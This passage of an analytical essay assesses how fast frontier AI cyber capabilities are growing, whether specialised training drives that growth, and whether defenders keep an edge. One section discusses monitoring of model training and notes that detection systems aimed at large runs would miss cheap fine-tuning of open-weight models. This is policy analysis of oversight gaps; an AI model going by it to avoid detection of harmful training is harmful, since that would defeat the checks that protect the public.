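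In November 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute estimated that cyber capabilities were doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened this to 4.7 months, and Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster rate, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A developer planning six months ahead would have allowed for 1.7-fold growth using the November estimate, or 2.4-fold using the February one. The institute could not tell whether the latest rise was a new trend or a single jump.

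Testers who judged Mythos Preview by an early version would also have underestimated it. Epoch found that the early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the version Anthropic shared in April was much stronger.

### Specialisation or general progress?

The rise probably came mostly from general progress. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Mythos fits the earlier trend given its larger size and the time that had passed. Its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, had already brought a notable jump in February, according to IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, and GPT-5.5, from a different company, was also ahead of the trend. OpenAI's worst-case study helps explain why, since better planning and tool use would remove the weaknesses that had held gpt-oss-120b back and would also help with many other kinds of work.

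Some evidence suggests that specialised versions can do better still. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that outside tests suggested GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good as Mythos at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch estimated that the ordinary GPT-5.5 was about four months behind Mythos. Specialised training could have closed that gap, but GPT-5.5-Cyber may also have refused fewer requests, and some comparisons used the weaker early version of Mythos. Outsiders also don't know how much of Mythos's training concerned security.

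If general progress was the main cause, watching for specialised training would have given little warning. Developers would need to test every new general model in each dangerous domain, even if the previous model had done badly there. The seven-month lead, like the rise in FrontierMath scores, comes from comparing successive models, so it doesn't show how fast any one of them learned.

### Would anyone notice the training?

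Specialisation takes chips and data, so people might notice it before it succeeds. This is most likely when the developer keeps the weights private, because customers then have to fine-tune the model through the developer's systems, where the developer can inspect what they do. OpenAI now automatically monitors the training of its most capable models when they use tools, and aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting a problem. It estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much compute as the activity being monitored.

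An open-weight model can be trained further on anyone's chips. Davidson and colleagues point out that a system for detecting the largest training runs would miss cheap improvements. They cite an estimate that the compute used to train GPT-4 cost about $50 million. The attacker in OpenAI's study could spend $1 million, which is 2% of that estimate, and many fine-tuning runs cost far less.

Data may be harder to get than chips. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of their biology data took more expertise than a novice would have. An attacker in biology would also need to do laboratory work, which takes equipment, materials and time. In cybersecurity, by contrast, much of the practice material is software that anyone can copy. The cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, issued a warning in June. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight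 Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, interprets it as a sign that the agencies no longer think powerful hacking AI can be kept out of malicious hands.

### Can defenders specialise too?

Defenders can use the same models, and in cybersecurity they have some advantages. They can study their own code openly and try an attack on a test copy as many times as they need. Wallace and colleagues estimated that their modified model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level security puzzles. An attacker making that many attempts on a live system would risk detection.

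Early access gives defenders a further advantage. Palo Alto Networks, a security company in Anthropic's programme, reported that frontier models did a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. But the programme initially covered only a limited group of organisations, and finding a flaw protects users only once they install a fix. If finding a flaw takes three weeks and most users take three months to install the fix, a four-month head start would be enough, but a one-month head start would leave most users exposed. Epoch expects wide access to models like Mythos would force people to fix flaws much faster.

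In biology, an AI might design a promising vaccine in a day, but people would still need months or longer to test and manufacture it. An attacker would face slow laboratory work too, but would not have to show that the result was safe.
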